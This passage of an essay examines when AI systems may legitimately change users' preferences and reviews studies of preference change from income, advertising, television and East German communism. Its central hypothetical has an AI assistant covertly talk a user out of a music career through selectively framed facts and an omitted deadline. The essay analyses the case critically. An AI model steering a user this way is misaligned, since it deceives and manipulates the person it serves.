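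The ban can also stop a system from protecting people. Suppose Bob is about to become a conspiracy theorist because of a website that has nothing to do with his AI system. His preferences would change this way without the system, so if it prevents the change by warning him, it has influenced him. Under constrained real-time reward, the system would have to let him become a conspiracy theorist.

Farquhar and colleagues can answer the charge of excessive caution because they object only to using people's preferences as a means to a reward. A tutor rewarded for its pupils' test results could leave them fond of algebra, as long as it got no credit for results that came from that fondness. This allows harmful side effects as well as beneficial ones. It also gives a trainer no reason to help Diana come to like exercise, even if she asks it to. Carroll and colleagues instead suggest that if no action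 is better than inaction by all of a person's possible preferences, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for a feed designed to hold people's attention, but much less so for a therapy chatbot, since a patient's illness may cause her to object to treatment.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Besides the three in the table above and myopic reward, they cover real-time, final and initial reward, and "privileged reward", which scores every step by one θ that the designers choose as correct. Privileged reward can still push the poet into misery if the designers choose his ambition. They find that all eight objectives either permit influence that people would have reason to object to or are too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product,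 and they don't rule out a better ninth objective. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to make a difficult trade-off. Designers can limit systems to changes that are unambiguously good, at the risk of favouring inaction, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

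## The view that some influence on preferences is legitimate

Parents, teachers, therapists and friends change what people want, and most people are glad of at least some of it. A child who had to be coaxed into reading may grow up to love novels. People who hold this view therefore reject a general ban on influence. Kanwal and Tran add that nobody could obey one, because any system that structures people's choices affects what they learn to do and so what they come to want. The difficulty is finding a test that separates good influence from bad.

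### Whether a want's origin matters

One possible test is where a want came from. Galbraith used it in *The Affluent Society* to answer economists who justified rising output by the wants it satisfied. He argued that in a rich country production also creates those wants, actively through advertising and passively as people try to keep up with their neighbours. If a man didn't want a new car until the manufacturer made him want it, selling him the car only satisfies a want that the manufacturer created. Galbraith concluded that a want can be urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.

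In a short 1961 reply, Friedrich Hayek agreed that people would not have most of their wants if nobody made the things they want, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Beyond food, shelter and sex, he argued, people learn nearly all their wants from others. Nobody would long for novels in a world without literature, yet it would be absurd to conclude that writing novels satisfies no real want. He also pointed out that no single producer determines what a consumer wants, because each competes with many others and with the rest of the culture.

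Hayek's reply refutes the general claim, since almost all wants are learned and a test that discredits learned wants would discredit nearly everything people want. It is less effective against the narrower complaint that some sellers instil a want to profit from it. His point about competition is also weaker for an AI assistant that talks to the same person every day than it was for car makers in 1961.

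Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes an origin that does seem to discredit a preference. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster argued that the fox's indifference is no reason to withhold the grapes, because it exists only while they are out of reach. By contrast, someone who has learned from trying both city and country life that they prefer the country will still prefer it when a city flat becomes affordable. Elster also distinguished sour grapes from the Stoics' deliberate training of their desires, which tends to make people think more of what they have rather than less of what they lack.

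The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply similar reasoning to poverty and oppression. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. The programme made them less content, but few people would say it wronged them. A system that had left their preferences alone, or tried to keep them satisfied, would have served them worse.

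### The case of the cellist

The proposed tests are easiest to compare on a single case. Ines, a 27-year-old accountant who wants to become a professional cellist, uses an AI assistant to plan her practice. Without telling her, it tries to talk her out of her ambition. For eight weeks it keeps mentioning how few applicants win a seat in an orchestra, praises her work at the firm, and doesn't remind her that applications to a conservatoire are closing. All its figures are accurate. Ines sells her cello and tells her friends that orchestras are dull anyway. She now rates her life 7 out of 10, up from 6, and says she is grateful.

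Ines's remark about orchestras sounds like sour grapes, but she could also have learned it from a frank look at the profession. Pettigrew's weighted average would balance her earlier preferences against her later ones, whereas the tests below are meant to show whether the assistant should have changed her preferences at all.

### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps the assistant should serve the preferences Ines would have under better conditions. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this as the goal for a future superintelligence. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known, and Yudkowsky calls this hypothetical request Fred's volition. Under the full proposal, the superintelligence would extrapolate what all people would want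 "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where their extrapolated wishes agree.

Extrapolation can change more than factual beliefs. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Because Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. If Ines wanted to play in an orchestra only to please her father, and wished she could stop living for his approval, the same reasoning might leave that ambition out of her volition.

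Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less reliable. "Spread" means it could come out in several ways. "Muddle" means the person contradicts herself, for example by being unhappy whichever option she gets. "Distance" is how much explaining she would need before she agreed with the result. Ines would readily agree that she wants to know the odds, so the distance there is short. Once she knew them, she might or might not still audition, and she might regret whichever she chose. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system facing so much uncertainty should not guess. He would also demand much stronger evidence for steering people towards something than for warning them away from it.

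Yudkowsky has a stricter rule for people. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept their decision, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. Under that rule, the assistant could tell Ines the odds, but would then have to help her practise if she still wanted to. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would need different precautions, but an assistant that knows Ines only from their conversations is closer to the position of a human friend.

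Carroll and colleagues classify extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward, in which designers choose the θ that scores every step. If they choose the θ of a well-informed Ines who still puts music first, the assistant should not have discouraged her. If the well-informed Ines puts the firm first, the assistant did the right thing, and it has no reason to be open about its aims unless the chosen θ penalizes secrecy.

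Both versions of Ines may know all the relevant facts. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in the simple simulation Conway's Game of Life could eventually die out. If we educated the hunter until he shared this curiosity, we would have given him a new wish, not uncovered an old one. Yudkowsky accepts part of this point. Fred, whose society has never heard of AI, would need years of education before he could say how to design one, and different possible Freds would probably design different ones. A year among professional musicians or a year studying career statistics would each teach Ines more, but the two could leave her with opposite plans. The result of idealisation may therefore depend on both her starting point and the education someone chooses for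 her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. The solution works when a person's preferences change because she has learned something or thought harder. When they change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so asking what she would want if she knew more does not show which to serve.

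### What she wants to want

People also have preferences about their preferences, like the researcher who disliked mushrooms but wanted to enjoy them. These meta-preferences could distinguish Diana, who might want to enjoy exercise, from Bob, who has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. The DR-MDP cannot represent this difference directly because its reward functions score actions and their results, not the change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that reward functions can evaluate those changes too. Before the eight weeks began, Ines would have scored the loss of her ambition very low, so the assistant should not have caused it.

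However, a system can influence meta-preferences too. The assistant could spend a month persuading Ines that mature people let go of childhood dreams, and then ask whether she would like help letting go. She might sincerely say yes. Appealing to a higher preference, about which meta-preferences to have, only repeats the problem. Designers could instead rely on the meta-preferences she had before she met the assistant. That would stop the assistant from creating the meta-preferences that permit its influence, but it would bring back lock-in, this time of her ideas about how she should change.

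Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, reject meta-preferences as a general basis for policies that last for decades, because sometimes there is nobody suitable to ask. They consider a planner choosing between a transport system based on electric cars and one based on walking, cycling and public transport. Both would run on renewable energy, but the choice will affect how residents like to travel, even after they move away. Residents may have no view about which tastes they would like to acquire, or may not realise that the plan will affect their tastes. The planner also can't consult people who have not been born.

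### How the change came about

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people can't avoid changing their values. People aren't born with an attitude to everything they will encounter, so new situations lead them to form new values. Sometimes they do this deliberately. Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of aspiration, in which a person pursues something whose value she can only partly grasp so far. For example, someone who finds jazz boring may keep going to concerts because she suspects she is missing something.

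Since a person may evaluate such a change differently by her old values than by her new ones, Ammann judges its legitimacy by how it came about. The main conditions are that the person directs the process herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. The concert-goer meets both. Someone who comes to love jazz because a cult has drugged and indoctrinated her meets neither, although she ends up with the same taste. If someone becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender keeps showing him videos about it, Ammann finds the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The viewer chose to watch the videos, but he did not set out to change, and the recommender may exploit compulsive habits.

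Ines resembles the man with the videos. She could have closed the app at any time, but she could not redirect a campaign she didn't know about. If the assistant had told her what it was trying to do and she had kept listening, the change would have been much easier to defend.

This standard can exclude good changes. A patient may agree to a treatment and still approve of it afterwards, even though she couldn't stop it or change its course once it began. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean forgoing a good change, because the alternative risks much worse ones. The women in Nussbaum's village are a harder case, because they did not set out to become angry about their water. A defender could say that the programme gave them true information they were free to reject, but the assistant did the same for Ines. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at what the programme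 and the assistant each left out, and whether each was open about its purpose.

An assistant that suggests only hobbies that fit a user's recorded tastes may never persuade her of anything, yet make her less likely to discover something new to care about. Ammann counts obstructing legitimate change as a possible harm too, so an assistant can't meet the standard just by reinforcing what its user already likes.

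### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their standard on the system's social role. They say a good assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she faces options that may not be comparable, it helps her make an informed choice without saying which is best. It also lets her values change through exploration, reflection, acts of will or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. But it does not always do as she says. If she wants to hurt someone in anger, it might try to dissuade her and refuse to help.

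They argue that developers already train systems partly this way. People who compare outputs for RLHF usually judge them by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not by what they would enjoy as users. On this interpretation, the comparisons are evidence about a standard of good assistance, and developers could use the same methods to teach a fuller version of that standard.

The assistant should not take sides in a choice like the one between music and accountancy, so it acted wrongly. Other roles permit more influence. A cello teacher who never told a weak student to reconsider would be a poor teacher, and a therapist may spend months helping a patient give up an ambition that is making her ill. Tying the standard to a role lets designers draw on what people already know about good teaching and therapy. But a company could sell Ines the same software as a "career coach" and claim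 more freedom to influence her. The standard also prohibits manipulation but leaves open what counts as manipulation, which is a large part of the original problem.

### Whether she is better off

The tests so far depend on what Ines wants, would want or had a say in. Substantive welfare criteria measure how well her life is going, using something such as health, happiness or meaning. Mattauch and Hepburn think these criteria may be the most practical guide when policies change preferences. A planner who aims to make residents happy still has to predict how their tastes will change, but does not have to decide which of their tastes to judge the result by. Economists have mostly studied the happiness people report in surveys. Mattauch and Hepburn consider these reports reasonably reliable, since people with higher scores smile more genuinely and are less likely to kill themselves. By this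 measure, the assistant helped Ines, whose score rose from 6 to 7.

Critics object that this is paternalistic. Ines may care more about music than about happiness, which is not obviously a mistake. Mattauch and Hepburn answer that governments can't avoid influencing preferences, because any street layout will do so, and that a government that ignores this endorses the influence that already exists. This is a good defence of city planners but a weak one of the assistant, because it could have planned Ines's practice as she asked without giving its opinion of her career.

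Happiness can also mislead, as Sen feared, because people get used to severe deprivation. Sen would instead look at capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. The assistant made Ines happier but reduced her capabilities by letting the conservatoire's deadline pass. Even two substantive criteria can therefore lead to different conclusions about her case.

Mattauch and Hepburn doubt that capabilities solve the general problem, because someone still has to decide how much each capability matters. Using the same weights for everyone brings back the charge of paternalism, while letting each person set her own makes the approach depend again on preferences that may change. Nussbaum lists the capabilities that matter but refuses to combine them into one score, which gives a planner little help in trading one against another. Mattauch and Hepburn see more promise in "fundamental" preferences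 for things such as comfort and security, but these leave many details of a city undecided and may themselves change over a century. They also admit that nobody can forecast very well what will make people happy by then.

### Limits on how far she moves

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in a proposal they call constructive alignment. The system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being over time, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints.

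| Constraint | What it requires | Result for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among her wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | Probably met, because giving up the cello ended a conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she has little wish that things had gone differently | Met, because she is grateful |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close enough to a baseline path | Depends on the limits |
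| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow on average | Met, unless the selective facts made her too pessimistic |
| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her options | Not met, because the deadline passed |

Successful persuasion makes inner coherence and reflective endorsement easier to satisfy. Ines's conflict ended because the assistant removed one side of it, and the assistant helped form the preferences that make her grateful in hindsight. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as final reward, and much of the protection against manipulation has to come from bounded influence.

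To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t) under π], E[θ(t) under π₀])

Here d is some measure of distance. The gap Δ(t) may never exceed a cap δ, and the gaps may not add up to more than a budget B. Unlike the no-influence baselines discussed earlier, π₀ can include taking action. For an AI tutor, it could be what a human tutor would do.

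To illustrate these limits, let θ be the weight that Ines gives to a career in music, from 0 to 1, and suppose it would have stayed at 0.9 under the baseline. The assistant lowers it by 0.05 a week for eight weeks, to 0.5, where it stays. By week 8 the gap is 0.4 and the gaps add up to 1.8. Each later week adds another 0.4. If B is 10, the assistant exceeds its budget in week 29, although it stopped lowering θ in week 8. A lasting change of any size will eventually exceed any fixed budget, so B means little unless designers also specify how long they will keep adding up the gaps.

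Kanwal and Tran intend the cap δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. With δ at 0.4, the assistant could have moved Ines from 0.9 to 0.5 overnight. The formula also compares averages, which can hide large effects. Suppose a policy is equally likely to move a person from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2, while the baseline leaves her at 0.5. Her expected preference is the same under both, so Δ is 0. Designers could fix the first problem by limiting how much the gap changes from one week to the next, and the second by comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do.

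These faults can be repaired, and Kanwal and Tran present their work as a sketch. They leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They also concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. A tight budget would have prevented the programme in Nussbaum's village from changing the women's minds.

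### If she had asked

Now suppose Ines had told the assistant that the cello was making her miserable and asked it to help her stop wanting to play professionally. Suppose too that it then did the same things as before, with the same results.

| Test | Without her knowledge | At her request |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised preferences | Depends on what a well-informed Ines would want | Still depends on that, though her request is evidence |
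| Meta-preferences | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Self-determination | Doubtful | Acceptable if she can change her mind |
| The role of an assistant | Wrong | Acceptable, but it should have mentioned the deadline |
| Life satisfaction | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Bounded influence | Depends on the limits | The same, unless her request changes the baseline |

Ines's request is decisive under the meta-preference, self-determination and role tests. The life satisfaction and bounded influence tests can treat the two versions alike, because the same change in Ines gets the same scores. That seems a serious defect in a test for a personal assistant, since most people would think the request mattered a great deal. The self-determination and role tests are also more practical for designers of a personal assistant, who can apply them without deciding whether music is a better life than accountancy.

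Consent gives little guidance when nobody can ask for the influence or refuse it. A city has to choose one street layout for people who disagree and for people who do not yet exist. People who have stopped hoping for clean water may not ask for help to want it again. In such cases, it is hard to avoid relying on some substantive idea of a good life.

Under every test, somebody has to choose the standard. Idealisation needs an account of which education counts, bounded influence needs a baseline, and a welfare criterion needs a definition of welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate separate standards for different kinds of AI system. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that this puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, so the communities with the best institutions for doing so could get the best results.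 Existing technology will also have helped to form the negotiators' preferences. Negotiation can't remove that influence, but it can let people who disagree challenge the choice of standard. If a company chooses the baseline and budget privately, it decides how far its product may change its users, and it may profit from the change.

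## Do wealth, advertising and technology change preferences?

Who sets these limits matters more if people's preferences change easily. Long before AI assistants existed, researchers looked for such changes in populations that grew richer, got television or lived under a new form of government. They often found that people acted or answered questions differently afterwards, but it is much harder to show that their preferences had changed.

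### What a study has to rule out

Suppose families in a remote district tell interviewers that they want fewer children than families there wanted ten years ago, before television arrived. Wages may have risen, so time spent on children means giving up more income. Television may have explained contraception or shown what an educated daughter can earn. People may still want six children but have learned that interviewers from the city disapprove. Some of the larger families may have moved away. In each case, the answers change while everyone's θ stays the same. And if θ did change, something other than television may have changed it.

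Researchers can address several of these possibilities by measuring incomes and prices, following the same people over time, comparing the district with similar ones that have no television, and checking what people say against the number of births. Information is the hardest to exclude, because nearly anything that could change a taste also teaches people something. Looking for a preference where its cause is absent doesn't fully solve this, since people take what they have learned with them.

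Bowles, who proposed that test, lists five ways markets and other institutions may change preferences in a 1998 review, including framing choices, setting the tasks people do all day and altering how they bring up children. He concedes that few of the five have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

### Wealth

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that growing up in a rich society changes what people value. His scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about whatever is in short supply. He added that people largely keep the priorities they form in youth, so a generation raised in security should continue to care less about money and order and more about self-expression.

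The scarcity hypothesis alone doesn't require preferences to change, since someone with a fixed utility function also cares less about an extra loaf when bread is plentiful. Only the claim about youth implies that two people in identical circumstances today will rank the same outcomes differently because one of them grew up poor.

Inglehart asked people which two of four national goals mattered most to them: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He classed people as materialists if they chose the first two and as postmaterialists if they chose the last two. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal among the youngest adults. Surveys repeated until 2006 showed that the younger cohorts did not turn materialist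 as they aged, which is good evidence that the gap came from when people were born, not how old they were.

People's choices of national goals are weaker evidence of changed preferences, because the right goal depends on the state of the nation. A person who has always cared equally about prices and free speech will sensibly choose prices when inflation is at 15%. In a 1999 survey experiment in Canada and Germany, Harold Clarke and colleagues replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with one about unemployment, and the share of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. The cohorts also differed in schooling and in their experience of war, so even a real change in values need not have come from wealth.

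A second line of research asks people how much money they need. From 1971 the economist Bernard van Praag asked survey respondents what income they would call good, sufficient or bad for their household. People with higher incomes gave higher figures, and a household 10% richer than another typically named amounts about 6% higher. Van Praag called this "preference drift", though some of the correlation may arise because people who want a lot of money work harder to get it. Both households rank incomes the same way, preferring more to less, but they call different incomes "good". Showing a change in preferences would require evidence that a pay rise changes what people will give up for money, for example by making a worker refuse a shorter week at a wage she once lived on happily.

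Lottery winners do not differ from other players with the same tickets in education, effort or upbringing, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize. Someone who wins $100,000 earns about $1,100 less a year, which is what we would expect if their taste for leisure stayed the same and they had more money to spend on it. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was wearing off, although the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. That lasting satisfaction would be hard to explain if rising aspirations had cancelled the benefit of the money.

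Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) studied the political views of 342 American lottery winners. Larger prizes made winners more hostile to inheritance taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but did not consistently change their broader views on inequality or on what government should provide. Winners could come to oppose a tax they now expect their heirs to pay without any change in their values.

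So money that arrives in adulthood seems to change people's interests more than their preferences. This doesn't refute Inglehart, whose claim was about childhood. A lottery winner also still lives among the same neighbours in the same country, whereas economic growth makes everyone richer at once.

### Advertising

Galbraith thought that advertising creates wants. The largest study of its effect on sales, *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021), suggests that one more campaign usually adds very little to sales. It covers television advertising for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. The effect is hard to isolate because companies advertise where and when they expect to sell. Shapiro and colleagues therefore relied on the way American companies buy airtime. Companies buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, and the rest depends on which slots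 happen to be free or cheap in each local market. Once the analysis accounts for the store, the season, national trends and the prices of the brand and its competitors, the remaining differences in advertising are close to accidental.

For the average brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.2%, counting effects up to a year later. The median effect was smaller, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviews of earlier research put the average effect more than six times higher, but they relied on published studies, and journals are more likely to publish large effects. For more than 80% of the brands, the last week of advertising cost more than it earned.

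If advertising barely changes what people buy, it can't be changing their tastes much in any way that affects purchases. But this conclusion applies only to additional advertisements for brands that mostly advertise heavily already. The method also removes persistent differences in demand between stores and trends common to the whole country, so the study would not detect it if fifty years of commercials had made Americans fonder of soft drinks in general, or people in one state loyal to a particular cola. Any effect it does find could reflect either viewers learning something or their coming to like the product more.

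*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2010) studies the persistent regional differences in what people buy. It combines records of what 38,000 American households bought in 238 product categories with a survey of where the shoppers had lived. For each category, it measures the best-selling brand's share of purchases of the top two brands, which varies a good deal between states. People who move face the same shelves, prices and commercials as their new neighbours, so any remaining difference in what they buy must come from their past.

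When someone moves to another state, about 60% of the gap between her brand purchases and those of people in the new state closes immediately. Suppose the leading brand of mayonnaise has a 70% share in the state she leaves and a 50% share in the state she moves to. The brand's share of her own purchases falls at once to about 58%. The remaining 8-point difference takes more than 20 years to halve, and some of it is still detectable after 50. People who move after the age of 25 also converge in the end, so these preferences are not fixed in childhood.

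Bronnenberg and colleagues show that people who were about to move bought much the same brands as their neighbours, so migrants probably weren't unusual shoppers before they moved. Where people lived before a brand existed also didn't predict whether they bought it later, which suggests that the preference comes from experience with the brand. The part of people's brand preferences that persisted after a move was larger for products that are heavily advertised or used in front of others, though it was substantial for other products too.

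This study comes closer than most to passing Bowles's test, because the old preference shows up in a place that did not produce it. Beliefs may still be part of the explanation, since Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" as shorthand for willingness to pay and explicitly include learning. A newcomer may stay with her old mayonnaise because she knows it is good and has never tried the local one, though this is less plausible in her twentieth year than in her first.

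### Television

Researchers have claimed that television changes preferences on much larger matters than mayonnaise. Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, used annual surveys of 2,700 households in 180 Indian communities from 2001 to 2003. During that time, 21 communities got cable television. The most popular serials on cable showed city women who ran businesses and controlled money. Jensen and Oster compared how the same women's answers changed over time in communities that got cable and in those that did not.

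Where cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and more likely to take part in household decisions. They also had fewer children, mainly by spacing births further apart. Jensen and Oster estimate that cable closed 45% to 70% of the gap between rural and urban areas, even though the average community had received it only six or seven months before the next survey. Attitudes had not been improving faster in these places before cable came.

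Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of Jensen and Oster's results from the original data, but several were weaker on closer examination. The survey listed six situations in which a husband might beat his wife, and women accepted beating in 1.6 of them on average. Cable lowered that number by 0.16. One of the six questions asked about a wife who misuses household money, though Jensen and Oster had described it as asking about a wife whose family fails to provide money or jewellery. Without that question, the effect fell to 0.11 and was only marginally significant. Cable had no effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every situation, and almost none on the attitudes of women without schooling, who made up 53.8% of the sample. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also judged the evidence on school enrolment too weak to support the original claim,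 and warned that 21 communities are too few to detect modest effects reliably.

A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog objects that the replication's funder commissioned it in advance, which gives replicators a reason to find something wrong and leaves the funder no graceful way to reject a poor result. This is a fair worry about how hard Iversen and Palmer-Jones looked for faults, but it doesn't explain away the mislabelled question or the missing effect on women without schooling.

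Even the original results are doubtful evidence of preference change. Whether a woman needs permission to visit the market depends on her family's rules as well as on what she wants. Her view of wife-beating is a moral judgment, and Jensen and Oster concede that television may have taught her only what the interviewer hoped to hear. They point to births, which a woman can't easily misreport. But a woman who learns from a serial that daughters can earn a living may want sons less even if her underlying values haven't changed. Interviewers also asked about sons only if a woman wanted another child. If cable changed which women wanted another child, it could have changed the average answer without changing any woman's preference for sons.

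The evidence from Brazil covers far more people and a longer period. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) studied the spread of Rede Globo, which had a near monopoly on the country's soap operas. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under in 115 of its serials, 72% had no children and 21% had one, while Brazilian women in 1970 had almost six on average. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. This let the researchers use census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare areas with and without the signal.

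In the published version of the study, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the television signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. That is about the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling, and it accounts for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

La Ferrara and colleagues took more care than most to show that the programmes mattered. Fertility did not fall in an area before Globo arrived, and a signal in neighbouring areas made no difference. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect. The decline was greater among women close in age to the heroines of that year's programmes. Parents also gave their children characters' names. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included a current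 character's name, compared with 8.5% elsewhere.

Because the result is based on births, polite survey answers can't explain it. Income and prices don't explain it well either, since they would have had to change in each area just as the television signal arrived. Information could explain it, because serials about small, prosperous families may have convinced viewers that smaller families do better. The names parents chose are the best sign of a change in taste, since every name is free and a heroine's name gives a child no obvious practical advantage. But information could also play a part here, since parents can't choose an unusual name they have never heard. Stigler and Becker could also argue that television made some more basic commodity, such as distinction, easier to produce.

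### Four decades of communism

The East German state was involved in far more of people's lives than television, which viewers watched for an hour or two in the evening. It ran schools, workplaces and pensions for four decades and then disappeared, which gives researchers an unusually good chance to test whether preferences persist after their supposed cause has gone.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification, East Germans wanted the state to redistribute and intervene more than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in what each person stood to gain. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, and it was narrowing at a rate that would close it in one to two generations. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, used data from 27 years after reunification and found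 that the gap remained and was closing more slowly than before. It also appeared among people born after 1990, presumably because the East Germans in that group had learned their preferences from their parents.

*How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, a 2025 study of immigrants, compares views on how far the state should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, sickness, old age, raising a family and needing care. In 1997, East Germans who had stayed in the East differed from West Germans on all five, and by more than Turkish immigrants in the West did.

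It is less clear that communism caused all this. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that many social and economic differences along the later border existed before the Second World War. A fifth of the East's population then fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed systematically from those who stayed. If half of all East Germans had favoured a strong state in 1949, but only a quarter of those who left did, the share among those who stayed would have risen to 56% without anyone changing their mind.

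Selection of this kind does not easily explain why the gap was wider among people who had lived longer under communism, or why it narrowed once communism ended. Some change in preferences seems likely, though its size and cause are uncertain. An NBER summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, mentions two possible causes: schools taught the virtues of communism, or people got used to a state that did a great deal.

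### Payment and public spirit

Institutions can also affect people's willingness to help each other. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled that White House staff in the early 1950s gladly came in for Saturday morning meetings because they felt their work was important. Then the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and the meetings virtually disappeared.

Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 51 experimental studies of such effects. They write a person's contribution to a shared project as

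a = φ + s + λ₀(1 + λ₁ + λ₂s)

where φ is the return she gets from the project herself, s is the payment she receives for contributing, and λ₀ is the strength of her social motives. The number λ₁ is the effect on those motives of being paid anything at all, and λ₂ is the effect of each extra unit of payment. With no payment, both terms drop out. If either number is negative, payment "crowds out" social motives.

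In one of the experiments, 192 German students chose how much to contribute to a group, with no bonus, a small bonus or a large bonus for the highest contributor.

| Average contribution | No bonus | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if students were purely selfish | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Predicted if the bonus left their social motives intact | 37 | 42 | 62 |
| Observed | 37 | 38 | 53 |

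Without a bonus, the students contributed much more than selfish people would have. The small bonus made no significant difference, and the large one raised contributions only to about what selfish people would have given if offered the same bonus. Bowles and Polanía Reyes estimate that offering any bonus removed 21% of the effect of social motives, and that each further unit of bonus achieved 26% less than it would have if those motives had stayed intact.

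Yet λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ can all stay constant while this happens. The students may have had fixed preferences under which a paid contribution means something different from an unpaid one. People can also infer from a bonus that the task is unpleasant or that the organiser doesn't trust them. Bowles and Polanía Reyes therefore reserve the term "endogenous preferences" for effects that last after the incentive has gone. Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, similarly distinguish a situation that briefly brings out one side of a person from long exposure that changes who they are. Most laboratory experiments last an hour or two, so they can show only the momentary effect.

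*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a better-known field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, did test what happens afterwards. Some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed at the higher level after the fine ended. This passes the test of persistence, but the parents may have learned from the small fine that being late was not a serious offence, and been unable to unlearn it.

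Crowding out does not always occur either. Sethi's *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* collects the evidence on paying people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Modest payments raised vaccination in Sweden, but an American trial found that they put off people who were already hesitant. Researchers still disagree about whether Ohio's million-dollar lottery helped.

### Evidence that preferences are stable

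All these studies look for change where there is some reason to expect it, but psychologists and economists have also measured the same people's preferences repeatedly without intervening. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of such evidence, covering 358 measures of willingness to take risks and 579,114 respondents. Stability depended heavily on the measure. People's descriptions of their own attitude to risk, and their reports of how often they did risky things, were more stable than their choices in gambling tasks. Stability also varied with age and the kind of risk. The different measures agreed poorly with one another, which makes it doubtful that they all capture one underlying preference.

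Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) measured patience in about 1,400 people in Boston over two years by giving them real choices between money soon and more money later. The group's choices were almost the same in both years. Some individuals chose differently in the second year, but these differences were unrelated to changes in their income or family circumstances, so they look more like noise than a response to events.

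Measurement noise makes preferences seem less stable than they are, though researchers can partly correct for it. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives the usual standard for a reliable measure as a correlation of 0.8 between two tests a week or two apart. Many preference measures fall short of it. Suppose answers correlate at 0.6 after a week and at 0.45 after ten years, so that most of the apparent instability is already there after a week. If nobody's preferences changed in the first week and the noise stayed the same, the correlation between the underlying preferences ten years apart is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75.

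A high correlation shows only that people kept their places relative to one another. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not fall. Evidence that the boldest people at 30 are still among the boldest at 50 therefore can't exclude the sort of shift across a whole society that Inglehart described.

### How far and how fast

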